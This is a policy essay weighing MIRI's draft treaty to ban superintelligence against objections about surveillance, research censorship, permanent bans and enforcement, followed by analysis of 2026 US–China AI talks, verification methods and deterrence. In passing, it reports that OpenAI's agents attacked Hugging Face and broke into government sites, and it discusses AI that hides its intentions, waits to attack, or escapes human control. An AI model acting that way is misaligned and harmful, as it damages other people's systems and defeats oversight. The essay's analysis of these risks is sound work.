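The draft treaty supplies the numbers, inspectors and penalties that the Statement on Superintelligence leaves out, so it shows what a ban would do to people's freedom. Liberal critics, meaning those who care about individual freedom and limits on power, object that governments would have to watch computers and researchers worldwide, and might never give up that power. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of the agreement, but they think the race is more likely than the agreement to end in tyranny.

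### Limits on training and hardware

The draft would ban training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require permission for those that take between 10²² and 10²⁴. Developers could use at most 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Anyone could keep using existing models.

These limits are strict. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the treaty would ban training any more that large. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied only above 10²⁶, a hundred times higher. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and better methods keep making models of a given size more capable.

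A developer seeking permission for a training run would have to show officials all of its code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an official list, and officials could stop the run if the model's behaviour worried them. Officials could also exempt activities they considered safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving cars.

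The hardware limit is 16 H100s, Nvidia chips for AI that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anyone with more computing capacity than that in one place, or in one fast network, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Owners would keep their property and could use it remotely, but they would need approval to move it. Each country would have 120 days to give an international technical body a register of these clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and would update it every 90 days. Inspectors could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country.

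An Executive Council would supervise the technical body and approve these surprise inspections. At first it would have two members, the United States and China, which would have to agree on every decision.

### From a hobbyist to a data centre

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, running at half their top speed, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Scaling these figures to other hardware shows whom the draft treaty would affect. MIRI estimates that most home computers have between a tenth and a third of the capacity of one H100.

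| Hardware | Must be in a monitored facility? | Time to reach 10²² (permission) | Time to reach 10²⁴ (ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer | No | 1–3 years | 100–300 years |
| 16 H100s, as in a well-funded university laboratory | No | 7 days | 2 years |
| 24 H100s, or three standard servers | Yes | 5 days | 16 months |
| 1,000 H100s | Yes | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 H100s, a very large data centre | Yes | 2 minutes | 3 hours |

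A hobbyist could therefore train small models without telling anyone. A graduate student with 16 chips could do the same for a week, but would need the two inspectors' approval to continue. If the laboratory bought a third server, it would have to move its chips into a monitored building or have its own building monitored, whatever it used them for.

The limit on further training would be hard to enforce, because somebody could download an open-weight model and exceed the limit in 73 days with 16 chips, too few to require registration. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can find sites with 10,000 chips or more, but that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They suggest that the registration threshold might have to fall to eight chips.

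Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that research progress cuts the computing needed to reach a given level of capability by two-thirds every year. If that continued, officials would have to lower their limits at the same rate to give the same protection.

| Years of unhindered progress | Training ban equivalent to today's | Hardware limit equivalent to today's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ operations | 16 H100s |
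| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |

The hardware limit would cover the more powerful home computers after about three and a half years, and most of the others within five. A single invention could bring those dates forward. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

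Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and call such monitoring "certainly not morally desirable", so they would restrict research. Home computers could stay outside the limit for 30 years only if the computing needed for a given capability fell by no more than about 12% a year, instead of by two thirds, and if home computers themselves got no faster. A long ban on superintelligence therefore depends much more on stopping people from discovering better ways to build AI than on guarding data centres.

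### Watching computers

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has since co-founded a company that aims to automate work, argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause would probably require a global police state. He pointed out that chips and training methods improve, so even a worldwide ban that raised the cost of hardware elevenfold might delay cheap training by only a decade. He thought, based on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, that 10²⁴ operations might eventually be enough to train an AI as capable as a person. MIRI's draft would ban only training runs above that number. Barnett cited a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom in which everyone has to wear a tag with cameras and microphones so officials can catch anyone who misuses a cheap and deadly technology.

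Defenders of a ban reply that inspectors can concentrate on a few large sites, and that free countries already have such inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and few people would say this makes the country less free.

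This is a good defence of monitoring large data centres, but a weaker defence of the later years of a ban. Nuclear plants have not become three times easier to build every year. Most people also have no reason to keep uranium at home, but they use computers to write, read and talk to each other, so officials who inspected computers would learn much more about people's private lives than nuclear inspectors do.

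The need for surveillance may also have grown since Scher and colleagues wrote their draft. It restricts training but leaves people free to run existing models, because in August 2025 it was not obvious that those models could do much to help create superintelligence. The researchers warn that if a model could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would be more invasive. By October 2026 Anthropic was telling investors that its models increasingly performed its research. An agreement signed now might therefore require officials to check what people ask AI to do. Many AI companies already look for requests about biological weapons, but letting two governments look for requests about forbidden research would be a much larger step.

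### What researchers could no longer publish

The draft treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research that produces better AI chips. It would also cover methods for training AI on scattered computers, which could help people avoid inspectors. Officials would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit. Each country would have to stop its people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

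American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in their organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Monitoring only the company researchers would affect few people, but including everyone who attends the conferences would put much of an academic field under supervision. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that countries might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

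There are precedents, though some favour the critics. Since 1946, American law has treated many facts about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone discovers them, even in private. The government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether that rule violates freedom of speech. Until 1996, the United States also controlled strong encryption as a weapon. Those controls held back a technology the public turned out to need, since encryption now protects ordinary people's messages and bank accounts.

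Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, an AI research group, argued in 2023 that safety research and capability research are almost inseparable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful. If officials had to approve any safety work that might also improve capability, safety research would slow down, even though a pause is meant to give it more time. The draft treaty's exemption for safety evaluations covers only part of safety research.

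Scientists have sometimes accepted limits on research themselves. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975, biologists agreed not to carry out some of the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But those experiments needed particular organisms and a laboratory, whereas a better training method may consist of a few pages of mathematics, which a government would have to censor to stop the method from spreading. The need for such censorship is the most serious objection to the draft treaty, because without limits on research the ban would either fail or reach into people's homes.

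### Who would be left in control

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, fears that a strict regime would leave power over AI with a small group of officials and approved laboratories. He also expects interest groups to misuse safety rules. An industry that felt threatened by an AI system, or a union whose members might lose their jobs to it, could call the system unsafe and ask officials to block it. *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?* (Bhatti, 2025) reports both objections in its summary of a debate between Ball and Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

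Ball also objects that superintelligence is hard to define in a way that suits a ban. Most people would call a system superintelligent if it settled old problems in mathematics and sped up every science, but it might not endanger anyone. A broad ban would forbid such a system, and a ban narrow enough to allow it might forbid very little. MIRI's draft avoids this vagueness by limiting the number of operations used in training. Any unauthorised training run over the limits would legally count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. Developers would know what they may do, but only because the draft treats many harmless projects as dangerous.

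Some of the draft's details support Ball's fear about power. Military and intelligence data centres could get gentler inspections than commercial ones. Only the United States and China could veto surprise inspections of their own sites. Other governments could propose amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. One possible condition for ending the ban is a single AI project under worldwide monitoring, and that project would have no competitors.

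Scher and colleagues answer that the race also concentrates power, without anyone's consent. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they expect between one and ten people to control the most powerful technology ever made. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the present balance of power would last without a ban. The draft treaty would also forbid the Council's members from building superintelligence themselves, so they would gain less from their position than the winner of a race. But the members would keep their existing models, their military computers and a register of everyone else's chips.

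Ball prefers to let the law develop as people gain experience of AI, mainly through voluntary standards and lawsuits over harm. Tegmark replied that this works only if society survives its mistakes. He would leave superintelligence undefined and make companies show in advance that certain disasters are very unlikely, as nuclear reactor operators must for meltdowns. His proposal would require companies to open their models to experts, but it would not by itself give anyone a reason to watch universities or home computers.

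### A temporary ban that nobody lifts

A ban based on Tegmark's standard might still last a very long time. Barnett argued that nobody knows how to prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions, so if governments demanded proof of safety, companies might not be able to provide it for decades. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

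Some temporary bans have been lifted, and others have become permanent. Biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombining DNA fairly quickly. Germany ordered a three-month shutdown of some of its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the shutdown became part of a permanent phase-out. The moratorium on nuclear tests above ground began in 1958 and became a treaty in 1963. Few people regret that treaty, so a permanent ban is not always a mistake.

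The draft has no end date. It suggests that governments might lift the ban once researchers have years of success in solving safety problems and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Amendments need the consent of both founding members, so either could keep the ban in force after the other had concluded it was no longer needed.

Whether the ban continues or ends by default would matter a great deal. Suppose that the two governments review it every three years, and that at each review each has an independent 30% chance of wanting to end it. If ending the ban takes both votes, there is a 39% chance that it survives ten reviews and lasts 30 years. If continuing it takes both votes, the chance is below 0.1%. An expiry date would therefore answer much of the objection, though it would also let either government end a ban that was still necessary. An expiry date also doesn't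 guarantee that a treaty will end. The Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons originally ran for 25 years, but its members made it permanent in 1995.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments should prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard the safety problems are, and that leaders could still settle for a shorter one later. By then, however, the officials, inspectors and protected industries that benefit from the ban will have reasons to keep it.

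### The power to stop everyone else

A worldwide ban has to bind countries that never agreed to it. Members of MIRI's agreement would not normally sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to non-members. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, justifies this by citing "the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". If a country seemed to be working towards superintelligence anyway, members could freeze its assets, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave with a year's notice, but only after surrendering or disabling its large clusters.

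The draft requires that any attack be necessary and proportionate, that the attacker explain it publicly, and that it not serve as a pretext for seizing territory. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards. But the Council acts only when all its members agree, so the United States or China could bomb a data centre and then block a finding that the attack was unjustified.

Barnett and Belrose both thought such enforcement powers could become worse than the problem. Barnett compared AI with tax havens, which survive even though most governments would benefit from closing them, because each haven gains so much. He thought countries would have a much stronger incentive to develop AI, so a lasting ban would probably need a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join. Belrose feared that global enforcement would make permanent tyranny much more likely,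 and considered such tyranny an existential risk in itself.

MIRI has partly addressed the fear of a world government. It dropped an earlier plan for a highly centralised authority and left most inspection, and all military force, to national governments. The result looks more like joint rule by two great powers over one technology than like a world state, though a citizen of Brazil or India might not find that much better.

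One of Barnett's critics replied that a global tyranny was extremely unlikely, because people and governments would almost certainly abandon the pause before they accepted one. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's population already lived in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states had dominated much of the 20th century. The critic's argument suggests that democracies would avoid tyranny, but it also implies that they would abandon the ban when it became hardest to enforce. Autocratic governments would sacrifice less by keeping the ban, because they already watch their citizens closely.

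Much of this disagreement depends on how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. If a treaty cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 7%, and lasting tyranny were half as bad as catastrophe, the treaty would be worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of lasting tyranny by less than six percentage points. If the initial chance were 1% and the treaty cut it by the same proportion, the limit would be 0.6 points. Barnett agreed that a police state would be better than a catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but thought the evidence for one was weak. Belrose was optimistic because developers can inspect and adjust every number in a model, which nobody can do with a human brain. They were writing about GPT-4, nearly three years before hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

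### Resilience instead of prohibition

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject restricting who may build powerful AI, an approach they call nonproliferation. They argue that restrictions get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. They also leave a few companies supplying everyone, so a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it. And a society that depends on keeping AI away from dangerous people will be badly prepared when those people get it.

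They would rather make society resilient, meaning able to absorb harm and recover from it. People can often stop an attack at its target without controlling the tool behind it. For example, email providers filter out fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and software companies can use AI to find weaknesses in their own programs before criminals do. These defences don't restrict anyone's research, and they would still be useful if AI turned out to be less dangerous than MIRI believes.

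Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can keep up with attack. Some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than protecting against them. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers could have better AI for a while before everyone had repaired their systems. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of attack that nobody had prepared for.

Resilience works better against people who misuse AI than against AI that nobody controls. A hospital can recover from a cyberattack, but an AI that waited to attack until it could win would leave no chance to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such an AI, but a government that is unsure whether they are right can still follow much of their advice, because better defences help whether or not it also restricts training. MIRI's own plan would use part of the pause to protect critical infrastructure.

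### How much restraint a liberal can accept

Interest groups could capture the rules under any kind of restraint, including the audits and incident reports that American legislators have proposed. Large companies can influence which tests count and who performs them. Courts, open rule-making and rival auditors can limit this danger but not remove it. The other objections are weak against audits, which inspect a few companies and leave people free to train models and publish research.

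A short international halt is harder to judge. Suppose governments watched only sites with more than 10,000 H100s, which Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find. If an operator just under that limit were still to need two years to break the training ban, as in MIRI's draft, the ban would have to start at about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors would have no reason to visit universities, and researchers could publish what they liked. But the ban would allow much more powerful models than MIRI's would, and at the present rate of progress, just under six years from now 16 chips could do the work that takes 10,000 today.

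By then, governments would have to either let the halt lapse or start restricting research and small computers. The objections about surveillance, censorship and permanence apply fully to those restrictions but hardly at all to the first six years of the halt. A liberal who takes the danger seriously could therefore support a halt at large sites that ends unless legislatures renew it. Even that halt would still raise the fear of an overpowerful enforcer, because somebody would have to stop the countries that refused to join.

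## The US–China talks and the objection that restraint hands over the lead

MIRI's draft treaty would begin with the United States and China, where nearly all the leading AI developers work. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to hold regular talks and to warn each other of serious accidents, but neither agreed to slow down. Trump's officials say slowing down would itself be dangerous, because China could then take the lead.

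### From Beijing to Shenzhen

During Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The first session took place in New York in September, days after the heads of several American AI companies had called for a slower pace. China's foreign ministry rejected that call and warned against "spreading panic", the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). The executives' main request failed in both Washington and Beijing.

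After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The American version is in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The two governments also described their November meeting in Shenzhen differently.

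| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence", meaning AI in general | Uses "AI" and records no such agreement |
| Regular talks (September) | A Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits | An AI Dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Military decisions (November) | Humans must always take part | AI must stay under human control, with no mention of military limits |
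| Safety rules (November) | "Minimum guardrails", which Trump did not define | Joint work to prevent risks, with no specific mechanism |

Both sides agreed on the incident channel but have explained little about it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said on 10 November that it would let each government alert the other to serious incidents. He also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

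Such a channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents have broken into an Australian government portal and several US government sites, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. If agents like these entered a Chinese ministry's network, Beijing might mistake an accident for American espionage, and a prompt warning from Washington would help. But the channel would not make such accidents less likely.

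Describing the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). According to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026), he also said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". In a speech at the same summit, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". These statements are compatible if he wants a few mild rules between two governments and no world body. But a serious slowdown would probably destroy too much value for him to accept.

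The most specific result was Bessent's announcement on 20 November that both presidents wanted humans to take part in any military decision AI makes, and did not want AI to carry out major military actions autonomously. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that nobody has said whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden made a narrower promise to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. Both promises restrict how armed forces use AI but do not limit how fast companies build it.

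Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies from renting the best American AI chips in data centres abroad. They already could not buy these chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. So Bessent, who is in charge of talking to China about AI, also helps to restrict its supply of computing power. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but its account of the meeting did not mention the chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

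The US and China scheduled a second AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In early December, Trump and Xi were preparing to meet for a fourth time, at the G20 summit in Miami. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the two countries' armed forces were also working on an agreement to prevent accidents, but that disagreements within the US administration had slowed it.

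These results fall far short of the treaty that marchers demanded five days before the Shenzhen meeting. Exchanging testing methods could contribute to the tools for pacing AI development that laboratory employees requested in July, but neither government has said it wants the methods for that purpose.

### The case for staying ahead

Bessent insists that the United States "must stay ahead". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) quotes him as calling American AI companies "our shield" against foreign AI. His position is a version of the strategic objection to restraint, which makes three claims:

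1. A country that slows down alone loses its lead.
2. A country cannot check whether a rival has kept a promise to slow down.
3. The lead is itself a defence, so losing it puts the country in danger.

Someone who accepts only the claim about slowing alone can still support an agreement with China. But if nobody can verify compliance, each side may suspect that it is slowing alone. According to the claim about defence, a side that lost the lead would lose more than pride and profits.

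### How many months the United States could spare

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk's more recent estimate is six to seven months.

The table gives a rough calculation of how a pause would change this lead. It assumes that every American company stops completely while Chinese companies continue. In the last column, Chinese companies progress at half their usual speed during the pause.

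| Length of American pause | Lead left from 4 months | Lead left from 7 months | Lead left from 14 months | Lead left from 7 months, China at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 2.6 months | 5.6 months | 12.6 months | 6.3 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | 11 months | 5.5 months |
| 6 months | China leads by 2 | 1 month | 8 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | China leads by 8 | China leads by 5 | 2 months | 1 month |

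The United States could therefore probably pause for three months, and perhaps for six, without falling behind. Pausing for a year would carry a serious risk of falling behind. One of the 90-day waits that Dario Amodei proposed would delay the United States by at most three months, but six such waits could delay it by more than the largest lead that Epoch measured.

Chinese progress might well slow if American companies stopped. Matching what somebody else has achieved is easier than going beyond it, because the follower knows what is possible and can often copy the method. Followers can also train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If American companies released nothing new, these answers would gradually become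 less useful for training.

Whether China could take the lead also depends on chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent's view that China is "probably many years behind" in making them. China could reach the American level with less computing power and still struggle to move past it. But Bessent noted that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could legally buy, because they were trying to build their own. A long pause would give them time to succeed.

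The same dependence on American work weakens the case for racing. American companies have spent enormous sums since 2023, and the US government has repeatedly tightened its limits on chips, yet China is still only about seven months behind. If Chinese developers learn from each American advance, going faster mainly brings both countries to dangerous capabilities sooner. The spending and the chip limits may still have kept China from catching up completely.

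### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, which makes the models "open-weight". The strongest American models are mostly closed, so customers can use them only through the company's servers. People therefore often treat the gap between open-weight and closed models as the gap between China and the United States. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. That estimate included American open-weight models such as Meta's, so it does not measure how far China trails the United States.

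The gap between countries affects what the Chinese army or state could do with AI, while the gap between open-weight and closed models affects what a criminal anywhere could do with a downloaded model. If Beijing told its companies to stop publishing their models' parameters, the danger from criminals would shrink, but China would be no further behind. Bessent expected the September talks to cover both open-weight and closed models.

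Open publication also limits how much a pausing country could lose. If a Chinese company overtook the Americans and published its model, American companies could download it and build on it. But they could not rely on this for long, because a company or government with a real lead would have good reason to stop publishing.

Public comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the American lead is larger than public comparisons show. Nobody outside the companies, and perhaps the intelligence agencies, knows how much larger.

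### What inspectors could check

Frontier AI needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, large buildings and a great deal of electricity, all of which are hard to hide. The claim that nobody can check a rival's promise is therefore too strong, though each method of verification can miss something.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | How many advanced chips a country has, and where | Smuggled chips, unrecorded domestic chips, chips rented abroad |
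| Site inspection | Whether a declared site holds the hardware its owner declared | Undeclared sites, and work that ended before inspectors arrived |
| Power and satellite monitoring | Large data centres, including undeclared ones | Small or disguised sites, and what the computers are doing |
| Checks on training runs | Whether a developer stayed within agreed limits | Runs on unregistered chips, and better methods that need less computing |
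| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Secret projects that instruments overlook | Projects whose staff are loyal or frightened |

Smuggling and China's own chip production complicate chip tracking, which would be fairly easy if every advanced chip came from the few factories that make the best ones today. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Inspectors would also need access to China's chip factories. A chip's location does not reveal who is using it, which is why the American rule of 16 November covers remote access.

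Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment and power lines of a large data centre. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts, about as much as a small city. A site with 10,000 needs about 15 megawatts and could be mistaken for an ordinary factory. Even at a known site, satellite images cannot show whether the owner is training a new model or serving customers with an old one.

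In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way to check this. Each chip would regularly save a short digital fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a full record of the training run, including the data and code. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and repeat small parts of the declared run to see whether the fingerprints matched, without watching the whole run.

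Random checks can detect cheating by inspecting only a small share of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. But if the country never registered those chips, inspectors could check every registered chip and find nothing, so the checks depend on a complete register. Shavit's method also suits the large initial training runs of 2023 better than newer methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

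A 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches to verifying international AI agreements. Some use security features in the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, including whistleblowers. The report said that much of this still needs substantial research. If the methods fail independently, four that each have a 40% chance of catching a violation would together have an 87% chance. But one small site full of smuggled chips could defeat several of them at once.

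By MIRI's figures, a party cheating on a halt with 10,000 H100s at a hidden site would take about 19 months to match the computing that Epoch thinks xAI used to train Grok 4, its leading model of mid-2025. In six months, the site could do less than a third of that computing. Because training methods keep improving, governments could verify a six-month halt much more easily than a ten-year one.

Verification does not have to be perfect. In an assurance game, a country needs only enough confidence that its rival will slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, it also needs the threat of a penalty, and the penalty must grow as detection gets worse. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty must be twice as large as if they caught every one.

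The larger obstacle is that neither government has agreed to any of this. Inspectors who can tell what a chip is doing might also learn trade or military secrets. The 2026 talks concern what each government chooses to tell the other, which is useful but not verification. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments have not explained how anyone would monitor even their understanding about military decisions.

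### When a lead protects, and when it provokes

Bessent's image of a shield makes most sense as a claim about time. If American companies have a model seven months ahead of China's, they can use it to find weaknesses in important software. The software's owners then have about seven months to fix them before a Chinese model can find the same weaknesses.

This protection comes from the gap in capability and doesn't require fast development. If both countries developed AI at half their present pace, the same gap would last 14 months, and the owners would have twice as long to make repairs. Bessent's claim is therefore a good reason not to slow down alone, but it favours a joint slowdown over a race. An American lead also protects only against foreign attacks, so it did not protect Hugging Face from OpenAI.

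The claim changes if AI becomes so powerful that whoever has it first could dominate everyone else. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, considered this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country on the verge of superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system and everyone might die if it didn't. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin by spying and secretly spoiling training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres.

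Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and say it already describes the situation. They want governments to make the threat explicit and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to make more chips in the United States. But they oppose a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence, because China would notice it and respond. They argue that a lead large enough to dominate China would invite an attack.

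They start from a prisoner's dilemma and add sabotage as the penalty. The earlier game can be used to work out how reliable the threat of sabotage has to be. Suppose a catastrophe is as bad for each side as winning the prize is good, and sabotage destroys a racer's prize without changing the risk of catastrophe. If sabotage works more than about 22% of the time, slowing down is the better response to a rival that has slowed down. If it works more than 71% of the time, slowing down is better even when the rival races. Between those figures, each side does best by copying the other, so deterrence alone might not stop a race that had already begun.

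Critics doubt that governments would know when to carry out the threat. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that countries cannot reliably observe each other's progress. Chips and buildings are poor guides if a new method suddenly makes training much cheaper, so a government might attack too early or too late. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected to the comparison with nuclear deterrence, in which a government threatens to retaliate if attacked. Under this kind of deterrence, a government would have to strike first on uncertain information.

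Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied that deterrence has never needed perfect information. Nuclear powers also leave some of their red lines vague, and a rival may hold back because it doesn't know exactly where they are. That is reasonable, but *Superintelligence Strategy* treats AI that does its own research without people as a central danger, and developers such as Anthropic are gradually approaching AI of that kind. The published accounts of the September and November meetings don't mention any limit on it.

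Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, helps run one of the competing companies. VOA reports that in an essay of 22 November he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of AI a thousand times more capable than people, and urged researchers to leave the "default path". If he is right about control, winning the race would not protect the winner. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

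Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reached a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They argue that the assumption that makes racing to superintelligence attractive also makes it self-defeating. A government would race only if it expected a decisive military advantage, but that belief gives its rival a reason to go to war before the race is over and encourages developers to risk losing control of the system. Even a victory could destroy democracy at home, because the few people who controlled the system would no longer depend on anyone else.

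Katzke and Futerman assume that the AI race is an assurance game, which is true only if governments share their level of concern about losing control of AI. An official who expects a decisive advantage but thinks engineers will stay in control is still in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman can answer that the risk of war remains, but that may not change the official's mind.

Their argument also applies only to a decisive advantage. Bessent's example, defending computer networks, is a more modest advantage, and China would hardly start a war over it. But the United States does not need to build superintelligence first to gain that kind of advantage. Trump claims much more when he says "whoever wins SI wins", which is the belief that *The Manhattan Trap* considers self-defeating.

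### Whether China is running the same race

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that there was little evidence that the Chinese state was trying to reach superintelligence first. American executives and politicians had described a race with China for years, partly because it helped them to resist regulation and justify spending. He warns that such talk could start a real race. If Washington acts as though Beijing is racing, for example by restricting its access to chips, Beijing has more reason to race.

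China's official plans largely support him. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims to have AI devices and agents in use across most of the economy by 2030, and sets no date for superintelligence. Chinese companies are more ambitious than the government. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive said that his company's ultimate aim is superintelligence.

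Critics can also reply that countries can race without having identical goals. If Chinese companies match each American model within seven months, American companies feel pressure whatever Beijing intends. China's foreign ministry rejected the executives' call to slow down, even though a slower American pace would have helped China catch up. The ministry may have feared that a slowdown would harm Chinese companies, or suspected that the call was a trick to hold China back.

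Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument fits an assurance game in which governments misjudge each other. In the version of the two-developer game where the threshold for slowing down is 29%, a president who puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 20% will race, while one who puts it at 40% will slow down. Speeches and headlines could move an estimate by that much. Two countries could then race even though neither wanted to, and each would take the other's haste as proof that it had been right to race.

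Governments cannot escape this by deciding to trust each other, because a rival racing in secret would also deny it. For the same reason, Xi's call to keep AI under human control is weak evidence of what China will do. Beijing would give stronger evidence if it delayed a leading Chinese model that had failed a safety test, or let foreign inspectors into a large data centre. Washington has not offered to do either itself.
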